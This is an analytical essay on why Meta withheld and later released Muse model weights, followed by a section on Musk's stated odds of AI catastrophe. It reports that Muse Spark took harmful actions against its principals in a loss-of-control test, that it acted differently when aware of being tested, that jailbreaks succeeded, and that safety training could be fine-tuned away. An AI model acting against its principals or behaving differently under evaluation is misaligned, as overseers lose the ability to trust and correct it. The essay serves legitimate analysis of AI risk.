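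The results for loss of control were more mixed. In one test, which gives a model opportunities to act against the people it works for, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable limit for models with certain abilities. Meta published this limit the same month it launched the model, so it may well have known the approximate result when it chose the number.

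Apollo Research tested Muse Spark independently and found that it recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. This offers some reassurance about the ratings, but Meta acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could make its results look credible.

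Muse Spark was weaker at hacking. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model had solid basic knowledge but completed none of the ten multi-stage attacks in the harder test. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published in July 2026, shows that the success rate on a standard set of hacking challenges rose from 65.4% for Muse Spark to 92.9% for its successor. Meta could no longer rule out a "high" rating in cybersecurity either. It was now selling access to outside developers, so it added safeguards for them and again rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The rate of harmful actions in the loss-of-control test fell to 1.1%.

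Muse Glimmer was the easier model to publish under the framework because it has only 30 billion parameters and Meta rates its chemical and biological risks "moderate or lower" in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

Muse Spark Open is harder to justify. Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which cites SiliconANGLE. That model probably has most of the abilities behind version 1.1's "high" ratings, and Meta can't monitor the people who download Muse Spark Open. To publish it under the framework, Meta has to show that the risk is "moderate or lower" even if an attacker trains the model further.

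Meta gave the open version extra safety training, but an attacker may be able to undo it quickly. That was true of the earlier safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues compared with data filtering. The framework requires Meta to update its preparedness report when it makes a closed model open. To be convincing, the update would need to include test results from a copy of the model that Meta had trained to be dangerous.

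## Why did Meta keep its strongest models closed?

Meta has never fully explained why. Most likely, its best models became products it wanted to sell, though the biological risk it found in Muse Spark probably also contributed. Meta published the weights of its strongest model in July 2024, but it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. It published the weights of a later version of Muse Spark that October, three days after launching a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder.

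### Meta's releases since Llama 3.1

| Date | Model | Did Meta publish the weights? | Other ways to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters | Yes, at launch | Cloud companies and Meta's own apps |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Yes, at launch | The same, and soon a paid interface priced at about Meta's cost |
| Announced by April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | No | None; Meta reportedly abandoned it |
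| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | No | Meta's AI app and website, and a private preview for selected partners |
| July 2026 | Muse Image and Muse Video | No | Muse Image in Meta's apps; Muse Video only as a preview |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | No | A public preview for developers in the United States |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes, at launch | Users' own computers |
| By 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Yes, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open | Several companies that rent out access |
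| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | No | Subscriptions and a paid interface |

Meta was once willing to give away a model about as good as anyone's. Goldman reports that the largest version of Llama 3.1 matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and later funded AI safety work, said he had nothing against open models in general, but didn't think it was appropriate to keep releasing "ever more powerful versions".

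Meta announced four Llama 4 models and had released two of them when Zuckerberg spoke to Patel in April 2025. Behemoth, one of the other two, was so big that Meta had to build new infrastructure to finish training it, and it was never released. ThreatCluster, which summarises reporting by The Register and others, says Meta abandoned the project and lists this among the company's setbacks that year, along with Llama 4's disappointing performance. If Meta gave up on Behemoth because it wasn't good enough, the decision doesn't show how Meta would treat a model it considered dangerous.

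That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced on the way to superintelligence. That was about eight months before Meta launched its first closed model, so he didn't make up the concern afterwards to justify keeping it closed. But he didn't name a model or a danger, and a company that wanted to start selling its models could have written the same thing.

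OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, but any developer can pay to build on their models. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered this kind of access only to selected partners, which, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, made the model even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta said in one of its two announcements, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that it hoped to "open-source future versions of the model". Zuckerberg was more definite, writing on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

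Meta then widened access in steps. In July, it let developers in the United States sign up for Muse Spark themselves. Developers had been asking for this since April, according to *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026). On 10 August, Meta published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer model and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks" (*With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, Ars Technica, 2026).

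Fortune (2026) described version 1.2 at the time as Meta's most advanced model on the market. If Meta had published its weights that week, its best model would once again have been open. Meta instead waited nine weeks, by which time version 1.2 was its second-best model. It launched Muse Wonder on Monday 12 October and published the weights of version 1.2 that Thursday, as AFP reports in ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

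Meta published Muse Spark Open between 66 and 98 days after it launched the same version of the model, 1.2, as a closed product. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) identifies the version in its title. Version 1.2 came out after version 1.1, whose evaluation report is dated 9 July, and was on the market by 10 August. The gap is six months if measured from the launch of the original Muse Spark, but that was a different version.

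### Did Meta withhold Muse Spark because it was dangerous?

The best evidence that Meta withheld a named model because it couldn't mitigate a risk comes from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. He told Bloomberg that Muse Spark "actually triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training," and he singled out biological risk. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, which quotes the interview, adds that the model stayed closed because Meta couldn't safely contain these risks in an open release. That explanation is Telecomlive's summary and goes further than the words it quotes.

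Meta's documents from April support part of Wang's account. The preparedness report rated the model's chemical and biological risk without safeguards as "high," so Meta knew about the problem by then. The company's technical announcement, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), attributes the model's refusals to three measures: filtering the training data, additional safety training, and guardrails in the system around the model. Downloaded weights wouldn't include those guardrails or the user monitoring that Meta also relied on.

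The safety training wasn't especially robust either. Another AI model, adapting its requests over several turns, got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered forbidden requests in general, not just biological ones, and the attacker didn't change the weights. Meta says that outside testers also found a handful of ways past the safeguards, and that it fixed most of them in its own app before the launch. If Meta had released the weights in April, it couldn't have fixed the remaining flaws in copies people had already downloaded.

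Meta assessed Muse Spark's risk only for the way it planned to offer the model. In its June report on the model's Contemplating mode, in which several copies work on a question in parallel, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" for a chat interface inside Meta AI. Meta would have needed a separate assessment to publish the weights.

There are three reasons to doubt that danger was the whole explanation. The first is that Meta didn't give that explanation in its April announcements. It had a safety argument available and had done the tests, but it said only that it hoped to open future versions. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons has a strong incentive to say so immediately, because doing so makes it look responsible.

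The second reason comes from Meta's own test results. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-source models that it didn't name on the "bottlenecks" of an attack, the difficult steps an attacker would need help with. The table shows the scores of Muse Spark and the strongest of the three.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Strongest open model tested | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | +13.4 |
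| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | −6.3 |
| Carrying out the plan | 92.0 | 92.0 | 0 |

Wang was most worried about biology, but an attacker could already download a model that did better on that test. Withholding Muse Spark therefore protected the public less than its "high" rating suggests, at least in biology. These results don't settle the question, because they don't show what Muse Spark could do if an attacker with the weights trained it further. Meta also compared it with open models on only some of its biological tests. Under Meta's framework, the company can't dismiss a danger just because someone else's model already poses it.

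The third reason is that Meta published version 1.2 six months later. It probably knows at least as much biology as the April model, so either Meta found a safeguard that still works after people download the model or it became more willing to take the risk. Meta says it found the safeguard. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports the company's claim that the model met the release criteria in Meta's framework after the extra safety training. Under the mitigation condition, we would expect Meta to do this: withhold a model, work on the safeguards and publish once they are good enough.

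The same day, PyTorch, a software project that much of AI development relies on, announced tools for further training Muse Spark Open, both on examples and by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An attacker could use the same tools to undo the model's safety training.

### What was Meta selling?

In April 2025, Zuckerberg didn't think Meta had much to sell. He told Stratechery that Meta's new paid interface to Llama was meant as a reference version, so developers could try the model as Meta intended, and was priced at roughly the company's cost of capital.

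By October 2026, Meta was charging for access to its best model. Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race* reports subscriptions of up to $200 a month, a paid interface for developers and plans to license Muse Wonder to companies. Meta's shares rose by as much as 4.7% after the announcement. According to The Next Web, Zuckerberg also planned for Meta to take a small cut of the transactions handled by Muse, the personal agent it had launched in September. If Meta published Muse Wonder's weights, a competitor could offer the same model for less, say $100 a month, because it would have no training costs to recover.

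Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open reflects the same concern. The Llama 4 licence required only companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. The new one, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, requires a business with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model through an interface. A hosting company with revenue of $30 million could have sold access to Llama 4 without Meta's permission. To do the same with Muse Spark Open, it has to negotiate with Meta, which sells access to Muse models itself. The restriction doesn't improve safety, because it depends on a company's revenue and not on what its customers do with the model.

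The commercial explanation fits Meta's situation in October 2026 better than its situation in April. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it used the model mainly in its free assistant, and only selected partners could build on it. Meta gave up the benefits of openness months before it had any substantial revenue from the model to protect. It may have been planning ahead. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interpreted the private preview as a first step towards competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, and by July Meta was openly competing for them.

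The timing of Muse Spark Open also suggests a commercial motive. Suppose that, before considering the date, safety work and sales were equally likely to have determined when Meta published the weights. If the date depended only on when the safety work was finished, it could have fallen in any of the roughly 20 weeks between 10 August and the end of the year, so the chance that it would fall in the week of Wonder's launch was about 5%. If Meta was waiting until it had something better to sell, that chance might be 50%. The probability of the commercial explanation would then be 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%.

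That is too confident, though, because companies like to bundle announcements. Meta might have finished the safety work in September and held the news for a big week, or rushed to finish the work in time. If this raises the 5% to 25%, the probability of the commercial explanation falls to 67%. These numbers are invented, but the coincidence is still evidence unless the habit of bundling announcements is very strong.

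### Llama 4's reception

Llama 4 embarrassed Meta. Patel told Zuckerberg that Maverick ranked only 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Zuckerberg said his team could easily tune a version that would be "way at the top". Meta had already submitted such a version to the leaderboard. According to the newsletter Memorandum, independent testers found that the published model was weaker than the one on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's operators confirmed the discrepancy and changed their rules. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Llama 4 had not been on the trajectory Meta needed.

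The episode might have made Meta more cautious about openness, because testers could compare the two versions only after Meta published one of them. Meta also had a more innocent problem with other companies hosting Llama 4. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that several of them had bugs in their software, which gave many people the first impression that the model didn't work properly. A company that runs its model only on its own machines avoids this problem.

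Llama 4's poor reception explains why Zuckerberg rebuilt his AI group, but only indirectly why the new group's first model was closed. A company gives up little by releasing a disappointing model. If the reception had been the main reason, Meta would probably have closed its models while they were weak and opened them again as they improved. It did roughly the opposite, publishing Llama 4 and closing its models once they became competitive.

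Developers' shift to Chinese models may have been an important indirect reason. In late 2024, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. A company gets a lot of free improvements when so many developers build on its model, which was Zuckerberg's main business argument for openness. Developers later came to prefer Chinese models, so by 2026, publishing a model probably brought Meta less outside help than it had in 2024.

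### What could rivals learn from the weights?

Releasing a model's weights reveals its architecture and makes it easier to distil. Zuckerberg told Patel that distillation can capture 90 or 95% of a large model's intelligence in something a tenth of the size. At that ratio, a model the size of Muse Spark Open might be distilled into one with about 80 billion parameters, which is much cheaper to run. Rivals can also distil a closed model by sending it many questions, but its developer can notice this and block them.

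Muse Spark gave Meta more to protect than Llama 4 had. Meta claims that its new methods match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power, and it credits improvements in the architecture, training process and choice of data. A rival with the weights could copy the architecture but would learn much less about the training process and the data.

This worry also extended to national security. Goldman mentions a November 2024 Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

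Preventing distillation is a plausible reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, but Meta's later behaviour only weakly supports it. The licence for Muse Spark Open explicitly allows developers to distil it into smaller models. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation, while Zuckerberg's August essay set Meta apart from them. He wanted American open models to beat the Chinese ones, which requires publishing models worth copying. The remaining explanation is the value of a head start. Rivals can still learn from a model released openly after two or three months, but by then Meta has already improved on it.

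### New people in charge

Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025, after a deal of about $14 billion with Scale AI, which Wang had co-founded. Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*. LeCun, who had argued for publishing Llama 2, announced in November that he was leaving. The first model from Superintelligence Labs was also Meta's first closed model.

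This explanation fits the dates well, and people from closed laboratories may well be more comfortable with closed models. But Zuckerberg made the decision about Llama 2 himself, and he still controls the company. The same new leaders also published Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.2. The change of staff probably affected how much weight Meta gave to the arguments for closing a model, but it wasn't itself one of those arguments.

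*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports Wang's explanation that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced models, for reasons of security and performance. "Security" could cover anything from bioweapons to theft. "Performance" could refer to the trouble with companies hosting Llama 4, or to Zuckerberg's worry about Behemoth, that few people can run a very large model. Wang didn't mention revenue, although Meta had just begun charging for Muse Wonder.

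### The delayed agent and the hacking incident

On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse, its personal agent, for several months to focus on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) correctly identifies Muse as the agent. Some reports, such as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), called it an AI model, which makes it sound as if Meta had held back Muse Spark or Muse Wonder. Muse reads people's email, logs into their accounts and spends their money. To secure it, Meta added a separate store that keeps passwords away from the agent. It also added other agents that check what Muse reads for hidden instructions and request a human review before sensitive steps such as payments.

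The delay is evidence that Meta will postpone a product to make it safer, but it isn't evidence about open weights, because Meta was never deciding whether to let people download Muse. The delay was also consistent with Meta's commercial interests, as Zuckerberg described them. He argued in the same post that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies are liable if their models cause harm. By that reasoning, an agent that emptied users' bank accounts would have lost Meta customers and made it liable for the damage.

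The hacking by Meta's own AI that Aguirre mentioned doesn't explain the closure either, because it came to light months after Meta had launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The hacking is close to the danger from autonomous AI that Zuckerberg had singled out in 2023, yet in October Meta still published Muse Spark Open, a model it had built for long tasks with little human involvement.

### How did the conditions of 2024 hold up?

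Zuckerberg gave Patel four circumstances in which Meta might stop publishing its models, or at least find the decision harder.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A qualitative change makes publishing irresponsible | Too vague to test | Meta rated Muse Spark "high" before safeguards, but Zuckerberg never said which changes would count or when publishing becomes irresponsible |
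| The model shows harm that Meta cannot mitigate | Borne out for Muse Spark, if Telecomlive represents Wang correctly | Meta found a biological risk and kept the weights private, and Wang later gave the risk as a reason |
| Publishing no longer helps Meta | Too vague to test | Meta still publishes some models and not others, and only Meta can add up the costs and benefits |
| The model becomes the product | Borne out | Meta sells access to Muse Wonder and keeps the weights, though Zuckerberg had said only that the calculation would be "trickier" |

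The second verdict is the most generous because it relies on a reason that Wang gave after the launch, for a decision that also suited Meta's business. The verdict on version 1.2 would become "contradicted" if researchers fine-tuned Muse Spark Open and it gave them serious help with a weapon. For Muse Wonder, outsiders have only Wang's general reasons to judge by.

None of the four conditions covered the practice Wang described. In 2024, Zuckerberg was strongly inclined to publish, and Meta would have needed a specific reason to withhold a model. Two years later, Meta withholds its most advanced models by default and publishes them, if at all, once it has better ones.

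## What odds of catastrophe did Musk give, and where?

Musk's clearest figure is a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". He gave it at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, more than a year after he founded xAI. He didn't say what would count as bad or how soon it might happen. In two interviews with Fridman that covered the dangers of AI, in 2019 and 2023, he gave no odds of disaster. By early 2026, he wasn't sure that AI was the main risk he worried about.

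### Five conversations with Lex Fridman

Musk appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast five times between 2019 and August 2024. He began competing with OpenAI when he launched xAI in July 2023, between the third and fourth conversations.

In the first, Fridman asked Musk what he would ask a human-level AI. Fridman recalled in 2023 that Musk answered "What's outside the simulation", which reflects curiosity more than fear.

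Musk and Fridman discussed the danger of AI in *Elon Musk*, episode 49 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman suggested that humanity could escape harm from AI through safety research, settling other planets or merging with AI. Musk said there was a lot of investment in AI but not enough in AI safety, and he wanted a government agency to oversee AI. He described the arrival of superintelligence as a singularity, after which events become very hard to predict. He said there was "some probability it will be bad" and some probability it would be good, but he gave no figures. He wanted people to improve the odds.

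Musk's phrase "above zero percent" in that interview is easy to misread. He was discussing Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and meant the chance that it would let people merge with AI. He thought that chance might once have been one in a million and could improve to one in a thousand, one in a hundred and then one in ten, depending on how fast Neuralink progressed. He gave no odds for the danger that merging was supposed to address.

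Musk wanted these implants before the singularity, or soon after it. He saw "room for optimism" because the human brain already combines a very intelligent part, the cortex, with a much simpler one, the limbic system, which produces hunger and anger. The two work together, and the cortex spends much of its effort satisfying the limbic system. He hoped that a superintelligence could become a third layer. But this comparison only works if people do merge with AI, because a cortex can't survive without the rest of the brain, while an AI on its own computers could do without people.

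The third conversation, also titled *Elon Musk* (Lex Fridman Podcast episode 252, 2021), does include odds of catastrophe, though not from AI in particular. Musk was explaining why people should settle Mars. "For argument's sake", he put the chance of a civilisation-ending event at 1% per century, which he said was Stephen Hawking's estimate, and he compared a second planet to life insurance. In that passage he named the dangers of a third world war and population collapse. He thought the future would most likely be good.

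The fourth conversation took place in late 2023, just after xAI released Grok. Musk said he had been "somewhat of a Cassandra" on AI for over a decade, referring to the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed, but he again gave no odds. When Fridman asked whether he also worried about nuclear war, Musk said it could end civilisation, perhaps permanently, but he thought it was quite unlikely at the time.

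Later in the same interview, he also called the "woke mind virus" a civilisational threat. "Woke mind virus" is his name for a left-wing ideology that he accuses of opposing merit and suppressing discussion. He evidently calls very different kinds of danger civilisational threats, so listeners can't infer from his strong language alone how likely he thinks a disaster is.

The fifth conversation was mainly about Neuralink. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)* dates it to 2 August 2024 and notes that Musk speaks only in the first hour and 28 minutes of an episode lasting more than eight hours. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's outline, the chapter on merging with AI takes up about five minutes and the one on xAI about two. According to Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*, Musk said that Neuralink's long-term goal was to improve the symbiosis between people and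 AI by letting people communicate much more information. A year after founding xAI, he was still pursuing the remedy he had described in 2019.

### The numbers he gave elsewhere

Musk talked about AI with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, on 2 November 2023, after attending Britain's AI Safety Summit. Fortune quotes Musk as saying only that the probability of AI going bad "is not 0%", though people sometimes list this conversation as one in which he gave odds.

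This is a favourite expression of his. In 2019, he had used nearly the same words about merging with AI. In 2021, he told Fridman that success was now "in the set of all possible outcomes" for Starship, the rocket his company SpaceX was developing. When Musk says something has a chance above zero, he seems to mean people should take it seriously. That can be good advice about AI, since even a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. But "not 0%" could mean 0.1% or 50%.

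He was more specific in Riyadh the following October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI*, quotes him as saying that AI is "most likely going to be great", but that the chance of it going bad "could be 10% to 20%". He also called AI "a significant existential threat". xAI was reportedly in talks at the time to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, after raising $6 billion earlier that year, so Musk had a reason to reassure an audience of investors. He probably believed that the risk was substantial, because although he began with the good outcome, someone who only wanted to reassure investors wouldn't have volunteered a one-in-five chance of disaster.

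Musk is also widely quoted as telling the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation". That July, he again described the odds without giving a number. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he wanted to be around to see it even if it turned out badly.

| Date | Venue | What he said | Event he meant | xAI founded yet? |
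| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 49 | "some probability it will be bad" | The outcome of superintelligence | No |
| 2021 | Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 252 | 1% per century, "for argument's sake" | Any event that ends civilisation | No |
| 2 November 2023 | Conversation with Rishi Sunak, London | "not 0%" | AI going bad | Yes |
| October 2024 | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh | "could be 10% to 20%" | AI "goes bad" | Yes |
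| February 2025 | The Joe Rogan Experience | "only a 20% chance" | "annihilation" | Yes |
| July 2025 | Public remarks | "most likely" good | AI's effect on humanity | Yes |
| Early 2026 | Dwarkesh Podcast | "not sure AI is the main risk" | Unclear | Yes |

Musk gave both percentages for AI when he already had a company building it. His earlier warnings were urgent, but they don't show whether he thought the danger was larger or smaller before then.

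### What would count as going bad?

"Annihilation" normally means that nobody survives, while "goes bad" could also include outcomes that people survive. A government could use AI to keep power permanently, or an AI could take control and leave people alive but powerless. Both could still be existential catastrophes. "Goes bad" could also include a terrible accident from which people recover.

If Musk used the words precisely, he became much more pessimistic in the four months between Riyadh and his conversation with Rogan. If half of all bad outcomes involve annihilation, the 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad that he gave in Riyadh would imply a 5% to 10% chance of annihilation. The 20% chance of annihilation he gave Rogan would be two to four times as high.

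That is unlikely, because he offered the later figure as good news, as *only* a 20% chance. He more likely meant roughly the same thing both times. He tends to describe two futures, one wonderful and one in which AI destroys humanity, and pays less attention to those in between. According to Fortune, he had also spoken of a chance that AI will "go Terminator", after the films in which machines try to exterminate people.

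It is therefore reasonable to read the Riyadh figure as mainly about extinction or something close to it, but quoting it as Musk's odds of human extinction makes it more precise than his words were. It also isn't an estimate of everything that might go wrong, which would include dictatorships and serious accidents.

### Over how many years?

Musk set no time limit in the Riyadh remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, although the urgency of the danger depends heavily on the period he had in mind. The table shows the annual risk, assuming it stays constant over the whole period.

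| Period Musk might have had in mind | Yearly risk if the total is 10% | Yearly risk if the total is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| 30 years | 0.35% | 0.74% |
| 100 years | 0.11% | 0.22% |

The yearly risk is about 20 times as high if the same odds are spread over five years rather than a century. A government that believed the first row would have to treat AI as an emergency, while one that believed the last row would have decades to build institutions and learn from small failures. The risk probably wouldn't be constant, though. If the danger comes from systems more capable than people, the risk should be low until those systems exist and then rise.

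Musk's other forecasts in Riyadh suggest that he was thinking of the near future. He predicted that within a year or two AI would be able to do anything a human can, and that about three years later it would match what all humans can do combined, which would be between late 2028 and late 2029. But he may have expected the danger to last long after that, so these dates don't provide an end point for his odds.

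The 2021 figure, 1% per century, does have a time limit. At that rate, the total risk would take about 1,050 years to reach 10% and about 2,200 years to reach 20%. If Musk meant in Riyadh that AI might destroy humanity this century, he put the risk from AI alone at 10 to 20 times what he had assumed for all dangers combined three years earlier.

He could have had good reasons for such a change, because AI had improved enormously in those three years. But he had used the 1% to argue that humanity should settle Mars as insurance, and that argument works almost as well with 0.1% or 5%. It is probably a mistake to treat a number he chose for the sake of argument as his considered view.

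### Did he get the number from Hinton?

Musk credited the 1% to Hawking, and he may have borrowed the 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, whose argument about AI seeking control came up in LeCun's case. Hinton has publicly given the same range, and Musk knew of his warnings. Musk told Fridman in 2023 that Hinton had left Google and voiced strong concerns, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk responded in May 2024 to an article that quoted Hinton's warnings. In his Riyadh remarks, Musk gave the range without naming anyone.

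If Musk did take the range from Hinton, he may still believe it, since people often adopt an expert's estimate because it matches their own impression. But the two men's agreement would then be weak evidence that the range is right, because Musk would not have arrived at it independently.

In those remarks, Musk also didn't explain how he arrived at the figure. He could have estimated, for instance, how likely an AI is to develop harmful goals, how likely people are to notice in time, and how likely they are to stop it. Critics could then have disputed a particular step. Without those estimates, the figure is useful mostly as a report of how worried Musk was. He considered a disaster unlikely, but far too likely to ignore.

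### Did he change his mind?

Musk's statements seem to become more alarming and then less so. He first said the odds were not zero, then 10% to 20%, then 20%, and finally doubted whether AI is the main risk at all. Most of this apparent change could come from loose speech, since a belief of 15% or 20% fits everything he said in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 20% he gave Rogan is also the top of the range he had given in Riyadh.

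Musk's forecasts of AI's progress show how much his numbers can change. In Riyadh, he expected AI to match all humans combined by late 2029 at the latest. In early 2026, he told Patel that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in "maybe" five or six years, which would be 2031 or 2032. The two milestones are similar, though not identical, and the forecasts were made well under two years apart, yet the date moved more than two years later.

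Musk knows he has this problem with dates. In the 2023 interview, Fridman told him that he had asked Grok what Musk had been wrong about, and that Grok had mostly listed release dates Musk had promised and missed. Musk objected to the word "promised", but conceded that he was "pathologically optimistic on schedule". If he is similarly optimistic about AI turning out well, the danger is greater than he estimates. But someone who is too optimistic about schedules doesn't necessarily underestimate risks, so this is only a possibility.

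An interviewer would have to ask Musk the same precise question more than once to find out whether he had changed his mind, such as "What is the chance that AI kills nearly everyone before 2050?" If he answered 20% one year and 5% the next, the difference would be hard to attribute to wording.

### "I'm not sure AI is the main risk"

Musk made this remark when Patel asked him in *Elon Musk* about SpaceX's plan to settle Mars. Musk wants a city there so that civilisation can survive a disaster on Earth. Patel pointed out that Grok would be on the ship too, so if AI was the main danger, it would follow the settlers to Mars. Musk replied, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about," and said the important thing was consciousness.

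His reply is hard to reconcile with the earlier odds if he was still talking about the same danger. If AI has a 20% chance of annihilating humanity, another risk would have to be even larger to be the main one, and Musk hadn't suggested that any was. In 2023 he called the current probability of nuclear war quite low, and in 2021 he put the chance of any civilisation-ending event at 1% per century. He might have had a much longer period in mind, since he has also told Fridman that the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. That is certain over half a billion years, but it is no reason to be less worried about AI in this century.

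He more likely meant a different loss. He told Patel that most future intelligence will be AI and that humans will be a tiny percentage of it. As long as intelligence spreads into the future, he said, "that's a good thing", and ideally it would include human intelligence and consciousness. An AI that replaced people could still spread intelligence, so a catastrophe for humanity might not destroy what Musk said SpaceX should preserve.

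The odds someone gives can depend on which of these two standards they use, even if they expect the same things to happen. Suppose Musk thinks there is a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and that in half of those cases the AI would go on to explore the universe as a conscious being. He could say the chance of disaster is 20% if he cares about people, or 10% if he cares only about consciousness. Most people who hear the lower number would assume it refers to their own survival.

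Patel asked Musk to confirm that the AIs would continue the journey on Mars even if something happened to the humans. Musk said yes, then added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted to make sure people were "along for the ride". He had used the same phrase with Fridman in 2019, when he hoped that AI would bring people along by merging with their brains. In both interviews, he expected digital intelligence to dwarf human intelligence. But in 2019 he spoke of "our intelligence" becoming mostly digital, while with Patel he described people as a small minority alongside the machines.

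Musk also said that if there is a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over it. Patel suggested that this made him a doomer in some sense, and Musk answered that he was just trying to be realistic. He expected people to lose control of AI, which many researchers would consider a catastrophe in itself, but he still hoped for a great future.

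Suppose Musk thinks there is a 95% chance that AI ends up in charge, and that things can go badly only if it does. A 20% chance of disaster then implies about a 79% chance that an AI in charge would treat people well. Someone who agrees with him about control but gives such an AI only an even chance of treating people well should put the odds of disaster at about 48%. Musk's figure is lower mainly because he has more confidence in the values that developers can give an AI.

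## Why did Musk build AI he called dangerous, and how did he propose to make it safe?

Musk said he founded xAI because other companies would build superintelligence whether or not he took part, and he wanted to influence the outcome. That can be a good reason even for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous, but only if xAI reduces the danger more than it increases it by adding to the race. He hopes to make AI safe by building one that seeks the truth and wants to understand the universe, because he thinks such an AI would find humanity interesting and keep it around. In early 2026, Patel identified the plan's main weakness, which is that an AI can be right about the world without caring about people or being honest with them.

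### "A spectator or a participant"

In a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. He said that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it never works out. Pastis recalled the speech in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* on 12 July 2023, the day Musk launched xAI.

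That evening, Musk told two members of Congress that he would still pause superintelligence development if he could. He didn't think this was realistic, so he wanted to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. Two days later, he said people could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that spectators have little influence on the outcome. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) also quotes him as saying that he didn't want one company to dominate AI. He thought competition makes companies honest, according to a summary of the same talk in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*.

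Musk had acted on similar reasoning before. He told Fridman in 2023 that OpenAI grew out of his conversations with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to Musk, Page didn't care about AI safety and called him a "speciesist" for being pro-human. Musk estimated that Google employed about two thirds of all AI researchers at the time. Eight years after helping to found OpenAI, he thought it needed a competitor too.

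This history is awkward for Musk's argument because his first attempt to make AI safer by founding a new laboratory led to ChatGPT, which sped up the whole industry. He could reply that he had lost influence over OpenAI by then. He had proposed to take control of it, the other founders refused, and he left in 2018. He controls xAI, so he is protected against losing influence over it in the same way, but xAI could still speed up the industry again.

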